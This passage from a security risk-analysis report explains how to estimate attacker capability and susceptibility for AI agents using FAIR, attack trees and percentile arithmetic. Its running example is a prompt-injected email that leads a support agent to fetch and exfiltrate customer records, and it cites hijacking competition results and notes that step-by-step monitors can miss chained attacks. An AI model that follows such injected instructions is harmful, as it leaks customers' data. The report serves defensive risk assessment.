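| Knowledge of the target | Public (0) | Restricted (3) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0) | Moderate (4) | Easy (1) |
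| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total points | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Illustrative percentile | 50 | 70 | 60 |

For the first step, the attacker adapts published examples and keeps sending emails. Anyone can write to the company, and nobody looks at the emails that the agent ignores.

The second step is harder because of the database permissions. The rating applies only if the company has left a gap in them, because otherwise the step would be impossible and no percentile would describe it. Even with a gap, the attacker has to work out how the agent's database tool behaves, which the company doesn't publish, through exchanges spread over days that somebody might notice.

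The rating for the last step is still 60, assuming the records leave through a web request, which is the easier route.

The percentiles follow the same order as the points, but no published table converts between them. The bands alone would not have separated the first step from the last, since both count as Basic.

Each percentile also depends on how many attempts the company allows. In the definition of required capability, "can be expected to" has to mean a specific probability. Suppose it means a better than even chance, and an attacker at the 50th percentile succeeds on 2% of attempts at the first step. That attacker needs to send 35 emails. If the company blocked senders after ten emails and the attacker couldn't get around the block, they would need a success rate of about 7% to have an even chance. The rating of 50 would then be too low, even though the model and the email were the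 same.

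## Combining the steps into one requirement

The support agent's ratings are 50 for misleading the agent, 70 for fetching other customers' records and 60 for getting the records out. The analyst needs one figure for the whole path, and published methods give very different answers. Taking the hardest step gives 70, a level that 30% of attackers exceed. Multiplying the chances of passing each step leaves 6% of attackers. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about whether the ability that gets an attacker through one step also helps with the next.

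### What adds up and what does not

To combine values in an attack tree, the analyst gives each of the lowest nodes a value, then works upwards, applying one rule at "and" nodes and another at "or" nodes. The right pair of rules depends on the quantity. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) lists the usual quantities, including the least skill, time and cost and the highest probability of success. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) gives common rules for several of them, and *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) adds the number of experts.

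| Quantity | Steps that must all succeed | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Skill level | Highest | Lowest |
| Cost | Sum | Lowest |
| Time, steps in sequence | Sum | Shortest |
| Time, steps side by side | Longest | Shortest |
| Number of experts, steps in sequence | Largest | Smallest |
| Number of experts, steps side by side | Sum | Smallest |
| Probability of success | Product | Highest, or a sum |

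Timing can change the answer even when the steps stay the same. In an example from *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015), one route has three sequential steps that take 3, 5 and 7 units of time, for a total of 15. The other has two steps that take 8 and 9 units, but the attacker can carry them out at the same time, so this route is faster, at 9 units.

An attacker needs enough skill for the hardest step, and enough time and money for all the steps combined. FAIR's threat capability covers skill, time and resources together, so no single row of the table matches it.

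### MATRA: the hardest objective

Van hamme and colleagues' method, MATRA, uses the first row. They reason that an attacker will take the easiest path to each objective but has to achieve every objective. For the support agent, the analyst first picks the easier exit, rated 60 rather than 90, and then takes the highest of 50, 70 and 60, which is 70.

Van hamme and colleagues warn that this rule may underestimate the risk when several moderately difficult paths interact. Suppose a company has two weak points, each rated 70, that take unrelated skills to attack. Thirty in 100 attackers can exploit each one, and 51 in 100 can exploit at least one of the two, but the rule still gives 30. Their partial remedy is to examine every feasible vector as well as the easiest, and they leave a formal treatment to future work.

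The rule can also err in the other direction. If three independent steps each have a 50% chance of success for any attacker, all three succeed one time in eight, but the least likely step is still 50% likely to succeed.

Choosing the easiest option separately for each objective also assumes that the options work together. For example, the easiest way to mislead the agent might be through a public chat window, rated 40, but chat sessions can't access customer records. If the only other way in is rated 80, the path requires 80, but an analyst who picked the chat window would still report 70.

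### ATAG: multiplying along a graph

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for applications made of several agents. The analyst describes the agents, the connections between them and the language model behind each one. The tool looks up each model's known weaknesses and their reported attack success rates in a database, then draws an attack graph. When an attack step has several preconditions, the tool multiplies their scores together, then multiplies the product by the step's own score. When several steps lead to the same result, it keeps the highest score. The analyst ranks the attack paths by the score of each path's final result.

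When Gandhi and colleagues published, the database had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. They list a larger database and tests on bigger systems as future work, but do not discuss whether success rates along a path are independent.

Counting the same weakness more than once makes a large difference in one of the paper's own examples, an application that sorts and answers email using agents that all run on GPT-4o-mini. The rules for data theft rely on one weakness of that model at three steps. Some intermediate results also count towards a later step twice, once directly and once through the steps between. As a result, the weakness enters the final score seven times if the published rules are followed to the end. With an invented success rate of 80%, seven factors reduce the score to 21%, while three independent uses would give 51%. If the model either has the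 weakness or does not, a single factor of 80% is enough.

The success rates also come from attacks that particular researchers ran, so the score does not vary with the attacker. Gandhi and colleagues note that graphs of this kind can include the attacker's capability as a precondition, but their rules for agents do not include it.

### Why multiplying can mislead

Let T be the attacker's percentile. Since T is a rank within the whole population of attackers, it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Assume for now that each rating is a sharp threshold, so that everyone above it succeeds and everyone below it fails. The chances of passing each step on its own are:

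P(T > 50) = 0.5, P(T > 70) = 0.3, P(T > 60) = 0.4

Their product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%. But the same attacker faces every step, and anyone above 70 is also above 50 and 60. So:

P(T > 50 and T > 70 and T > 60) = P(T > 70) = 0.3

Of 100 attackers, 50 can mislead the agent, 30 of those 50 can also fetch the records, and all 30 can get the records out. Multiplying the separate chances of success at each step is equivalent to having a new, randomly chosen attacker attempt each one.

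The error from multiplying grows with the number of steps. If an attack has ten steps, each rated 50, half of all attackers can still complete it, but multiplying gives about one in a thousand. An analyst who multiplies can therefore make an attack look harder just by dividing it into more steps.

The steps' probabilities can be multiplied if each one is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines them this way, so their product is the chance of passing every step, by the chain rule of probability. For the support agent, half of all attackers pass the first step, 60% of those pass the second, and everyone left passes the third, so 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 30% pass all three.

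Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the same approach for nine kinds of cyber attack. They ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, which the experts have to read as success at all earlier steps. Suppose the required capability levels came in the order 70, 50, 60. An expert who considered only the previous step would put the last step at 80%, the share of attackers above 50 who are also above 60, and the product would be 0.3 × 1 × 0.8 = 24%. The right answer is still 30%, because everyone who reaches the last step is above 70.

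Real thresholds are not sharp, since luck plays a part in misleading a language model. For that case the analyst can multiply the chances for one attacker at a time and then average over the attackers:

P(path) = average over T of [p₁(T) × p₂(T) × p₃(T)]

Here p₁(T) is the probability that an attacker at percentile T passes the first step, and so on. Multiplying inside the brackets is correct as long as luck at one step is independent of luck at the next. With sharp thresholds, every p is 0 or 1, and the formula gives 30% again.

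With soft thresholds, completing the whole path takes more capability than the hardest step alone. Suppose an attacker at the 70th percentile has a 90% chance of misleading the agent, a 50% chance of fetching the records and a 75% chance of getting them out. Multiplied together, these give a 34% chance of completing the path. If the required capability is the level that gives a better than even chance of completing the path, it must be somewhat above the 70th percentile.

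### When the steps need different skills

The 30% figure also depends on ability being general. The Open Group's example of the network engineer who could not manage accounting fraud casts doubt on that. If the three steps needed unrelated skills, passing one would not make an attacker more likely to pass the others, and the correct figure would be 6%.

The Open Group assumes that the FAIR factors, such as threat capability and resistance strength, are independent. This assumption does not cover the steps of an attack path, so it does not justify multiplying across them.

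The support agent probably lies between the extremes. Misleading the agent and getting it to send the records out both depend on writing instructions that a model will follow, while fetching the records depends on a gap in database permissions. An analyst can group the steps by skill, take the highest rating in each group, and multiply the shares of attackers who meet those ratings. The writing steps require a rating of 60, which 40% of attackers meet, and the database step requires 70, which 30% meet. If the two skills are unrelated, 12% of attackers (0.4 × 0.3) have both.

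| How the skills relate | Share of attackers who can complete the path | Equivalent single percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 30% | 70 |
| Two unrelated skills, writing and databases | 12% | 88 |
| Three unrelated skills | 6% | 94 |

The last column shows the single threshold that would stop the same share of attackers. It can be well above every individual rating, because fewer people are fairly good at two unrelated things than at one.

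The share of attackers who pass every step can't exceed 30%, however the skills relate, because only 30% pass the hardest step. It can fall below 6% if attackers specialise, so that those who are good with databases tend to be poor writers.

How closely attackers' skills are correlated is an empirical question, but people who have learned one kind of hacking have often learned others. Language models may strengthen this correlation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instructs its simulated experts that language models' capabilities are generally correlated across domains. Attackers who rely on the same model for every step may therefore perform more as if they had one general ability.

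ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, tells smartcard evaluators to rate the whole attack path and normally count only the highest expertise that any part of it needs. In very specific cases they may use a "Multiple Expert" level, but only if the fields of expertise are strictly different. For working out an attack, an expert counts for 5 points and multiple experts for 7, so needing experts in different fields adds 2 points rather than doubling the score.

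### Other routes, bought tools and partners

Suppose an attacker could also pose as a customer who has lost access to an old email address, and persuade the agent to send that customer's records to a new address. If the hardest step on this route has a rating of 55, the requirement for the loss falls from 70 to 55. If a single general ability determines an attacker's success at every step, 45% of attackers can succeed, up from 30%.

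The usual formula for combining alternative routes overstates how much a second route helps attackers. Murray and colleagues combine two independent techniques as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which here gives 0.30 + 0.45 − 0.135 = 61.5%. But the 30 attackers in 100 who can manage the harder route are among the 45 who can manage the easier one, so the total stays at 45%. The formula is right only if the two routes need unrelated skills. Murray and colleagues model only one path per scenario, however, and list this simplification among their limitations.

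An attacker can also make up for a missing skill by buying a tool. If a tool lowers the database step from 70 to 40, the hardest remaining step is getting the records out, at 60, and the share of attackers able to complete the attack rises to 40%. Similarly, under ENISA's rules, evaluators separate devising an attack from repeating it, and assume that whoever devises it leaves a script that a different, possibly less skilled, attacker can follow. ENISA calls this a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

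Partners have a similar effect. If writing and database skills are unrelated, 12% of lone attackers can complete the path. Two attackers picked at random have a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of including someone above 60 in writing and a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of including someone above 70 in databases, so 33% of random pairs can complete the path. Real partners choose each other to fill gaps in their own skills, so the true figure is probably higher.

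Criminals already divide the steps of an attack among themselves. One of Murray and colleagues' models covers initial access brokers, who steal login details and sell them. The broker's work ends with the sale, but most of the harm may come later, when a buyer uses the login in an attack such as ransomware. The analyst should therefore rate the group that could form to carry out the attack, including what it can buy, and not just the person who sends the first email. The money to pay other criminals and the trust needed to deal with them also count as resources.

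### Time and detection

A path can fail even when every step is easy, because time and exposure accumulate. The Common Criteria points for the support agent show this. The database step alone scores 12 points, in the Enhanced-Basic band. For the whole path, the analyst takes the highest level of expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that any step needs, but adds the times of one week, two weeks and one week to get about a month. The total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 14 points, in the Moderate band. Adding the three step totals instead would give 20 points and a High rating, but would count the same expertise and knowledge several times.

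Time can also rule out a path. In ENISA's example, the operator deactivates a stolen smartcard within days, so an attack that needs a week to extract its keys is useless. But if the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Similarly, the four-week path against the support agent would fail if the company reviewed its database permissions every fortnight and closed the gap, no matter how skilled the attacker was.

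Suppose the company has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. Over ten steps, about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰) escape notice. If every step is rated 30, then 70% of attackers have the skill, but about 24% finish. On a two-step path whose hardest step is rated 70, 30% have the skill and 81% of those escape notice, so about 24% finish. The long, easy path is therefore about as well protected as the short, hard one, but only if the company monitors every step.

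That assumption may be generous for agents. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of multi-agent systems, finds that each step of an attack may look valid on its own. The system permits the input, the task looks reasonable, and the agent that passes on the request is authorized to do so. A monitor that checks one step at a time could miss all of them for the same reason, so the defender would have closer to one chance of detection than ten.

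Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their models treat each step as either a success or a failure. An attacker may get through a step but leave identifying traces that make a later one harder. The analyst can account for this by assuming a higher chance of detection at the later steps.

### When the agent does the attacker's work

All of this assumes that the attacker performs each step. In Van hamme and colleagues' case, however, the malicious customer only sends an email, and the agent performs the later steps within a single turn, supplying whatever skill they require.

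The requirement then covers only what the attacker must do personally. If the support agent could query every record freely, writing the email would be the only step that required skill from the attacker, and the path would need 50. With permissions in place, the requirement depends on who has to find the gap in them. If the attacker must find it and describe it in the email, the database step still counts at 70. If the agent might find it while trying to follow the instructions, the analyst should not rely on the 70.

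If the attacker hands the work over to the agent, the attack can fail in a different way, because the agent may drop or garble the instructions. *SynChain* (2026) models attacks in which the agent carries hidden instructions from one subtask to the next. The instructions can disappear when the agent summarises its memory, or the model may not act on them. If 70% of attempts survive each subtask (an invented rate), 34% survive three subtasks and 17% survive five. In *SynChain*'s tests on three systems of agents that operate computers, attack success collapsed beyond three links.

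Multiplying the success rates is correct here, provided each rate is measured only on attempts that passed the earlier steps. The attacker has already finished, and the remaining uncertainty is about what the agent will do. That uncertainty affects the number of attempts needed more than the skill required. If an email misleads the support agent 2% of the time, and the agent then completes each of the two later steps 80% of the time, each email has a 1.28% chance of causing the loss. The attacker needs 54 emails for an even chance of causing it, compared with 35 if the agent always completed the later steps.

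Longer chains can still be reliable after enough preparation. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested malicious "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads for a task, in which one skill leaves a false record for a later one to act on. Agents took the attacker's chosen action in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). The attack method runs each candidate chain and uses the results to refine it, so the attacker does much of the work in advance, and the rating of the first step should include that effort. The attacks also lowered the pass rate for checks on the user's own task from 86.7% in normal workflows to 56.3%, which gives an attentive user some chance of noticing.

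### A procedure for the analyst

1. **Remove the steps that the agent will do for the attacker.** Keep any step where a defence would still stop the agent, and include the work of preparing the instructions in the first step.
2. **List the complete routes to the loss.** Check that the options on each route work together. Carry out steps 3 to 6 for every route.
3. **Group the remaining steps by skill** and take the highest rating in each group.
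4. **Combine the groups into a range.** The highest rating overall gives the lower end of the requirement, for attackers with one general ability. For the upper end, multiply the shares of attackers who pass each group and convert the result back into a percentile.
5. **Lower the ratings for anything the attacker can buy or get from a partner**, then recalculate the range.
6. **Add up the time, and estimate luck and detection separately.** Discard the route if it takes longer than the company leaves it open. Otherwise, work out the chance that an attacker with enough skill finishes unnoticed.
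7. **Take the route with the lowest requirement.** If other routes need different skills, add the attackers who could use only those.

For the support agent, the requirement is between 70 and 88 if the attacker has to find the permissions gap, nobody sells a tool for it, and the company has blocked the route that uses a false identity. Between 12% and 30% of attackers meet that requirement. If each of the three steps also carries a 10% chance of detection, 73% of these attackers would go undetected, so between 9% and 22% of all attackers would complete the path. The analyst should record the detection figure separately from the requirement, because better monitoring would change only the detection figure.

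## Converting path difficulty into FAIR's factors

The support agent's path requires an attacker between the 70th and 88th percentiles. In the formula for susceptibility, Pr(TCap > RS), that range is a resistance strength (RS) by FAIR's own definitions, although the FAIR Institute's article on agents calls such a requirement threat capability (TCap). An analyst who follows the article and enters the range as TCap can get a susceptibility that falls when the attack becomes easier.

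### Difficulty belongs to the defended system

Resistance strength measures how capable an attacker a path can stop, so a path that only attackers above the 70th percentile can complete has a resistance strength at the 70th percentile. Closing the gap in the company's database permissions would change that figure. If a more capable group became interested in the company's customers, threat capability would rise but resistance strength would stay the same. The Open Group illustrates this with a rope, whose rated strength is the same whether a 10-pound or a 2,000-pound weight hangs from it.

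Required capability is therefore the threshold at which the two factors are equal. Attackers above it should usually succeed, and those below it should usually fail. The FAIR Institute may have meant only this. But FAIR software takes threat capability as an input, and that input has to describe the attackers.

The article also says that the controls in a Databricks security framework determine resistance strength. Controls like these make up much of a path's difficulty, so an analyst who followed both pieces of advice would count the same obstacles twice, once under each factor.

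This confusion predates AI agents. In *How to Leverage Threat and Attack Intelligence in your Risk Assessments*, Brockway (2018) asks whether a "high" threat capability in a risk report means that a loss is less likely, because few people have the skill, or more likely, because the attackers are good. In FAIR's formula, a higher threat capability can only raise susceptibility, although Brockway believes that FAIR treats it as making a loss less likely. An attack that demands rare skill does make a loss less likely, but FAIR expresses that as high resistance strength. Brockway wants to add a factor for attack complexity, rated by the teams who simulate attacks, but the existing resistance strength factor can include that rating.

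*Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (Tucker, 2025), a draft for the FAIR Institute, lists red-team exercises as a source of data on both threat capability and resistance strength. A red team's success mainly shows how much the defences can resist. It is evidence about real attackers only to the extent that the team imitated them well.

ATLAS can also help the analyst rate the defences, using the techniques on a path, and place real attackers on the scale, using records of what they have done. ISACA's *Evidence-Based Prioritization of Cybersecurity Threats* describes comparing attackers with defences by listing the techniques a group has used in similar campaigns, setting them against the organisation's controls, and judging which ones the group could carry out. A group known for misleading agents but not for exploiting database permissions might complete the first step of the attack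 on the support agent and fail at the second. The method can underrate a group that is able to learn, so ISACA also suggests considering the group's resources and adaptability.

The table sorts some possible findings about the support agent by factor.

| Finding | Where it belongs in FAIR |
|---|---|
| The path takes database skills and two weeks of probing | Resistance strength |
| The likely attackers have done similar things before and can pay for tools | Threat capability |
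| The path looks like hard work from outside | Probability of action, which lowers threat event frequency |
| A spam filter keeps some emails from reaching the agent | Contact frequency, or resistance strength if the filter is a step on the path |
| A reviewer stops records before they leave | Resistance strength |
| The attacker knows how to profit from stolen records | Loss magnitude |

An analyst could also count the spam filter twice. The Open Group treats such filters as reducing contact between attackers and the asset. An analyst who has already made the filter a step on the path should not also use it to lower the frequency.

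### The calculation, and two ways to get it wrong

Suppose the likely attackers lie between the 50th and 75th percentiles, the path gives a resistance strength between 60 and 80, and every value in each range is equally likely. All the possible pairings of an attacker with a strength form a rectangle 25 units by 20, with an area of 500. The attacker wins only where capability exceeds strength. That region is a triangle with two sides of 15, because the ranges overlap from 60 to 75, and its area is 112.5. So:

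Susceptibility = 112.5 / 500 = 22.5%

If new tools make the path easier, resistance strength might fall to between 40 and 60. The attacker would then fail only in a triangle with two sides of 10 and an area of 50, so susceptibility would rise to 450 / 500, or 90%. With 20 threat events a year, the expected number of losses would rise from 4.5 to 18.

Putting the path's requirement in the wrong place gives very different results:

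| How the analyst uses the path's requirement | Before the new tools | After the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| As resistance strength, with attackers at 50 to 75 | 22.5% | 90% |
| As threat capability, with resistance strength left at 60 to 80 | 50% | 0% |
| As both | 50% | 50% |

An analyst who enters the capability a path requires as threat capability will wrongly find that easier attacks make the company safer. Entering it as both threat capability and resistance strength always gives a vulnerability of 50%, as long as the computer draws the two values independently. Two draws from the same continuous range are equally likely to come out in either order, and the chance of an exact tie is zero. A path that anyone could follow and a path that only an intelligence service could follow would both score 50%. This mistake is easy to miss because 50% looks like a plausible vulnerability.

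The geometry is this simple only because the ranges are flat. For other distributions, the analyst can use a Monte Carlo simulation, which also works for flat ones. In the 22.5% example, an estimate from 10,000 draws will usually be within one percentage point of the exact answer.

The shape of the distributions matters more than the number of draws. The Open Group asks analysts for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. If each distribution is a triangle that peaks at the most likely value, the original ranges give a susceptibility of about 8% when the attackers' peak is 55 and the defences' peak is 70. Susceptibility rises to about 34% when the attackers' peak is 70 and the defences' peak is 65. The FAIR Institute's standard does not require a particular distribution, so the analyst should record which one they used and why.

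The range for resistance strength can also represent luck. If the distribution is uniform from 60 to 80, an attacker at the 65th percentile succeeds 25% of the time, one at the 70th succeeds 50%, and one above the 80th always succeeds. If required capability means the level that gives an even chance of success, it is the median of this distribution. Testers could measure points on the distribution from their own success rates. If testers at about the 70th percentile succeed in half their attempts, the median is about 70.

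The same range may instead mean that the analyst doesn't know how strong the defences are. Every attacker then faces the same unknown strength. There is a 25% chance that it is above 75, in which case nobody in this group can get through. If it is 60, the group succeeds 60% of the time. The average is still 22.5%, but over a year the company could see no losses or many. To show this, the simulation should draw the strength once for each simulated year and a new attacker for each event.

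For the support agent, a resistance strength between 70 and 88 gives a susceptibility of about 3% against attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and 64% against attackers between the 70th and 95th. The Open Group advises analysts to use separate scenarios for groups whose capabilities differ this much. If the less capable group makes 95 of every 100 attempts, calculating the groups separately gives about 6 losses. Merging them into one flat range from 50 to 95 gives about 36, because the flat range greatly overstates the share of capable attackers.

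### Whom the percentiles rank

The FAIR Institute's guidance, like The Open Group's, is inconsistent about which group the percentiles rank. The Institute's standard places threat capability on a scale for the "overall threat community" and measures resistance strength against the "overall threat population". Tucker's guide, however, says that analysts should estimate capability for a specific community, "not a general population", and that resistance strength is always relative to that community's capability.

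These could be compatible if the analyst picks a specific community and places it on the general scale. But the guide also suggests estimating a community's median or 90th-percentile capability, and an analyst could easily mistake a rank within the community for a rank among all attackers.

Suppose a community is spread evenly between the 50th and 75th percentiles of all attackers. Its 90th-percentile member is at the 72.5th percentile of all attackers, so a defence with a resistance strength of 80 stops that person. But an analyst who enters 90 for the attacker and 80 for the defence will wrongly conclude that the attack succeeds.

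Both factors can be measured on either the general scale or the community's own scale, as long as they use the same one. A defence rated 70 on the general scale stops 80% of this community, so it would be rated 80 on the community's own scale, and susceptibility is 20% in both cases.

If every attacker gains the same tool, their ranks stay the same, and so do their threat capabilities. But a defence that used to stop 80 attackers in 100 may now stop only 50, so its resistance strength has to fall from 80 to 50 even though the company has changed nothing. The comparison with a rope fails here, because a rope's strength in pounds does not depend on how heavy other weights have become.

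If only some attackers gain the tool, both their capability and the resistance strength change. Suppose the defence stops 80 attackers in 100, and the 25 attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles get a tool that lets them through. Now 45 attackers can get through, so resistance strength falls to 55 and the group with the tool ranks above that. Susceptibility to this group rises from zero to 100%. An analyst who raised the group's capability but left resistance strength at 80 could still find no risk.

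Percentiles also shift when the population grows. If 100 novices join the original 100 attackers, the person in the middle of the original group moves from the 50th percentile to the 75th with no change in skill. The defence now stops 180 of 200 people, so its resistance strength rises from 80 to 90, yet the same 20 people can still get through. This matters for agents because anyone who can send an email could count as a potential attacker.

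The analyst should record which attackers the scale ranks and as of what date. One option is to fix the population, for example as the people who were attacking similar systems in January 2026. New tools would then raise threat capability without changing resistance strength, but the scale couldn't rank attackers who became better than anyone in the original population.

Murray and colleagues' models use the number of actors, how often they attack, the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm it does, instead of ranks. When a tool spreads, the analyst raises the number of actors or their chance of success and does not have to re-rank anyone.

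### What counts as one threat event

If an attacker sends 100 emails, each with a 2% chance of success, the analyst can count them as 100 threat events or as one, but has to use the same unit for both frequency and susceptibility. The table assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently.

| How the analyst counts | Threat events | Susceptibility | Expected loss events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each email is an event | 100 | 2% | 2 |
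| The whole campaign is an event | 1 | 87% | 0.87 |
| Mixed: frequency of emails, susceptibility of a campaign | 100 | 87% | 87 |
| Mixed: frequency of campaigns, susceptibility of an email | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |

The two consistent methods differ because a campaign can count as only one loss. If the attacker stops after getting the records, 0.87 is the better figure. If the attacker continues and each success exposes different customers, 2 is better.

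The mixed methods are wrong by a factor of about 40 or more. These mistakes are easy to make because a mail server counts messages, while a threat report may count campaigns. The Open Group describes threat event frequency as a number of attempts, which suggests counting emails. But it also includes persistence in threat capability, alongside skill, resources and organisation, and sending 100 emails is a form of persistence. An analyst who counts each email as a separate event should not also rate the attacker as more capable for being persistent.

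For attacks on agents, the campaign is usually a better unit of analysis than the single attempt. Under the FAIR Institute's standard, an attacker whose capability is above a control's whole range always succeeds. If even the most capable attacker misleads the agent with only one email in five, no capability percentile guarantees success with a single email. Over a long campaign, a capable attacker may be almost certain to succeed, which fits the standard better.

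A large public competition shows how much the two units can differ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through material the agents read, and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants averaged about 19 successes each, although only about 3% of attempts succeeded, so the 3% figure alone could suggest that these attackers mostly failed.

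Where possible, the analyst should use a measured success rate for the whole campaign instead of calculating one from the single-attempt rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan of strong attacks on that model, which Anthropic has since replaced. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Calculating from the single-attempt rate, as if attempts were independent, gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. This calculation is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, probably because some scenarios were resistant to almost every attack.

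### The article's case studies

The FAIR Institute's two case studies show what happens when an analyst mixes up units and factors, though they contain no threat capability figure.

In one of them, an agent scans 500 vendors a day for security problems and emails them to ask for fixes. The FAIR Institute assumes that 0.5% of scans go wrong because of a hallucination or a successful prompt injection, and concludes that the agent will send 2.5 malformed legal messages a week. But 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day, or 17.5 a week.

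The mistake greatly changes the cost. The article puts the direct cost of an incident at $50,000 to $250,000. At 2.5 incidents a week, that comes to $6.5 million to $32.5 million a year, while the article reports $6 million to $12 million. At 2.5 a day, it comes to $46 million to $228 million. No company would let an agent send more than 900 damaging emails a year, so the 0.5% is probably too high, or most of the malformed messages would do little harm.

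The article also treats the rate of these incidents as threat event frequency. But an injection that has already produced a harmful email is a loss event, so multiplying that rate by susceptibility would adjust for failed attacks twice.

Scans are a poor unit for threat events, too. The agent can scan 500 vendors a day without a single attack if none of them has planted instructions. If one vendor plants instructions and leaves them in place, the agent may read them every day, so one decision by an attacker can lead to 365 exposures a year.

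Hallucinations need their own scenario because The Open Group distinguishes malicious threat events from errors and failures, and a hallucination has no attacker whose capability the analyst could estimate.

The article then recommends that a person approve every email and that a separate session, with no access to outside material, handle the sending. It says these measures would cut the annual loss from $12 million to less than $50,000 because human approval brings vulnerability to near zero, but it gives no resistance strength for the reviewer. An estimate of the capability needed would have been useful, because the attacker now has to get the agent to write a harmful email that also looks acceptable to a person. How many attackers could do that depends partly on how carefully the reviewer still reads after checking many drafts.

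The other case study covers a marketing agent that identifies promising customers from an internal database and can't send anything. The main threat is an employee who asks it for data they should not see, and the article estimates the loss at $200,000. Estimating threat capability would add little to this analysis, since an employee with access needs almost no skill to ask a question. The FAIR Institute proposes letting only the marketing analytics team use the agent and correctly counts this as a reduction in threat event frequency. It gives no figure for that frequency or for susceptibility.

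### The Rule of Two and a susceptibility near 1.0

The article claims that an unchecked agent with all three Rule of Two properties (untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to act externally) has a susceptibility near 1.0. If that were true, almost every attacker's capability would exceed the agent's resistance strength. Loss event frequency would then roughly equal threat event frequency, and there would be no reason to estimate threat capability.

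According to the article, entire loss paths disappear for agents with only two of the properties. If so, its suggestion about ATLAS would matter mainly for agents that have all three properties and some safeguard, such as a filter or a reviewer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and gives no probability, so the figure of 1.0 does not come from Meta. It also warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning. The Open Group distinguishes possibility, which is yes or no, from probability. The Rule of Two is a test of possibility. An agent with all three properties has a complete path from an outsider's text to a harmful action, but the test does not measure how often an attacker will complete that path.

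Test results suggest the probability varies widely. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Repeated attempts raise the probability, but the setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

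Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on it as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

A susceptibility near 1.0 may therefore be realistic for a persistent attacker and a weakly protected agent, but it is a poor default for every agent with the three properties. Most of these tests also measure only whether the model obeys the attacker. On a path like the support agent's, database permissions and outgoing filters could stop an attack even after the model obeys.

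The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot came much closer to 1.0, at least for some accounts. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that the attack ran for nearly seven weeks and relied on a faulty recovery tool, which sent password reset links to unverified email addresses. Attackers who knew about the fault probably needed little skill to exploit it. Because the fault was in the tool, making the language model more resistant to injection might not have helped.

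teiss' *Hackers exploited Instagram's AI-assisted password recovery tool to hijack over 20k accounts* quotes Meta as saying that attackers with a reset link could log in only if the account holder had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Susceptibility to this attack was therefore close to 100% for accounts without two-factor authentication and close to zero for accounts with it. The average depended on how many targeted accounts had this protection, and the attackers' skill hardly mattered. A single range for resistance strength would describe neither kind of account well, so an analyst should model them separately.

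A manager would learn more from two of The Open Group's labels than from a blanket 1.0. A risk is "fragile" if attacks are frequent and only one control keeps losses low, as with the accounts that only two-factor authentication protected. A risk is "unstable" if losses are low only because attacks are rare. An agent with all three properties and no safeguards may pose an unstable risk until attackers notice it.

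### Estimating susceptibility directly

An analyst with good records can avoid most of these problems by dividing the number of loss events by the number of threat events. The Open Group warns that working with lower-level factors can make an analysis more abstract and difficult without improving it.

Suppose the company with the support agent has recorded 50 campaigns against it, and six of them ended with stolen records, which puts susceptibility at 12%. The Open Group asks for ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and with 50 campaigns that range is roughly 6% to 22%. This estimate already reflects the attackers' skill, persistence and luck, and the difficulty of the path, so the analyst doesn't need to place attackers on a percentile scale.

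But the counts may be wrong. If nobody looks at the emails the agent ignores, the company will miss many failed campaigns and overestimate susceptibility. It will underestimate susceptibility if it misses successful campaigns because records left through a web request that nobody checked. The Open Group's definitions make underestimation more likely, because they count an unobserved loss as only a threat event.

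The ratio also goes out of date when the company changes the agent's model, tools or permissions. It is still a starting point for estimating the effect of a new control. If the attackers are spread evenly between the 50th and 75th percentiles, a susceptibility of 12% implies a resistance strength of 72, since 12% of that group lies above 72. A control that raises resistance strength to 74 would cut susceptibility to 4%.

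Starting from the observed ratio also reduces the effect of misjudging the attackers' capability. If the attackers actually lie between the 60th and 85th percentiles, the same 12% implies a resistance strength of 82, and a two-point improvement still cuts susceptibility to 4%.

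## How capable attackers are, and what AI assistance changes

The support agent's path requires an attacker somewhere between the 70th and 88th percentiles of capability. The company's risk depends on who wants its customer records and how many of those people are that capable. An analyst estimates this by profiling threat communities. The estimate goes out of date faster than it used to because an attacker can now get much of the necessary skill from an AI model.

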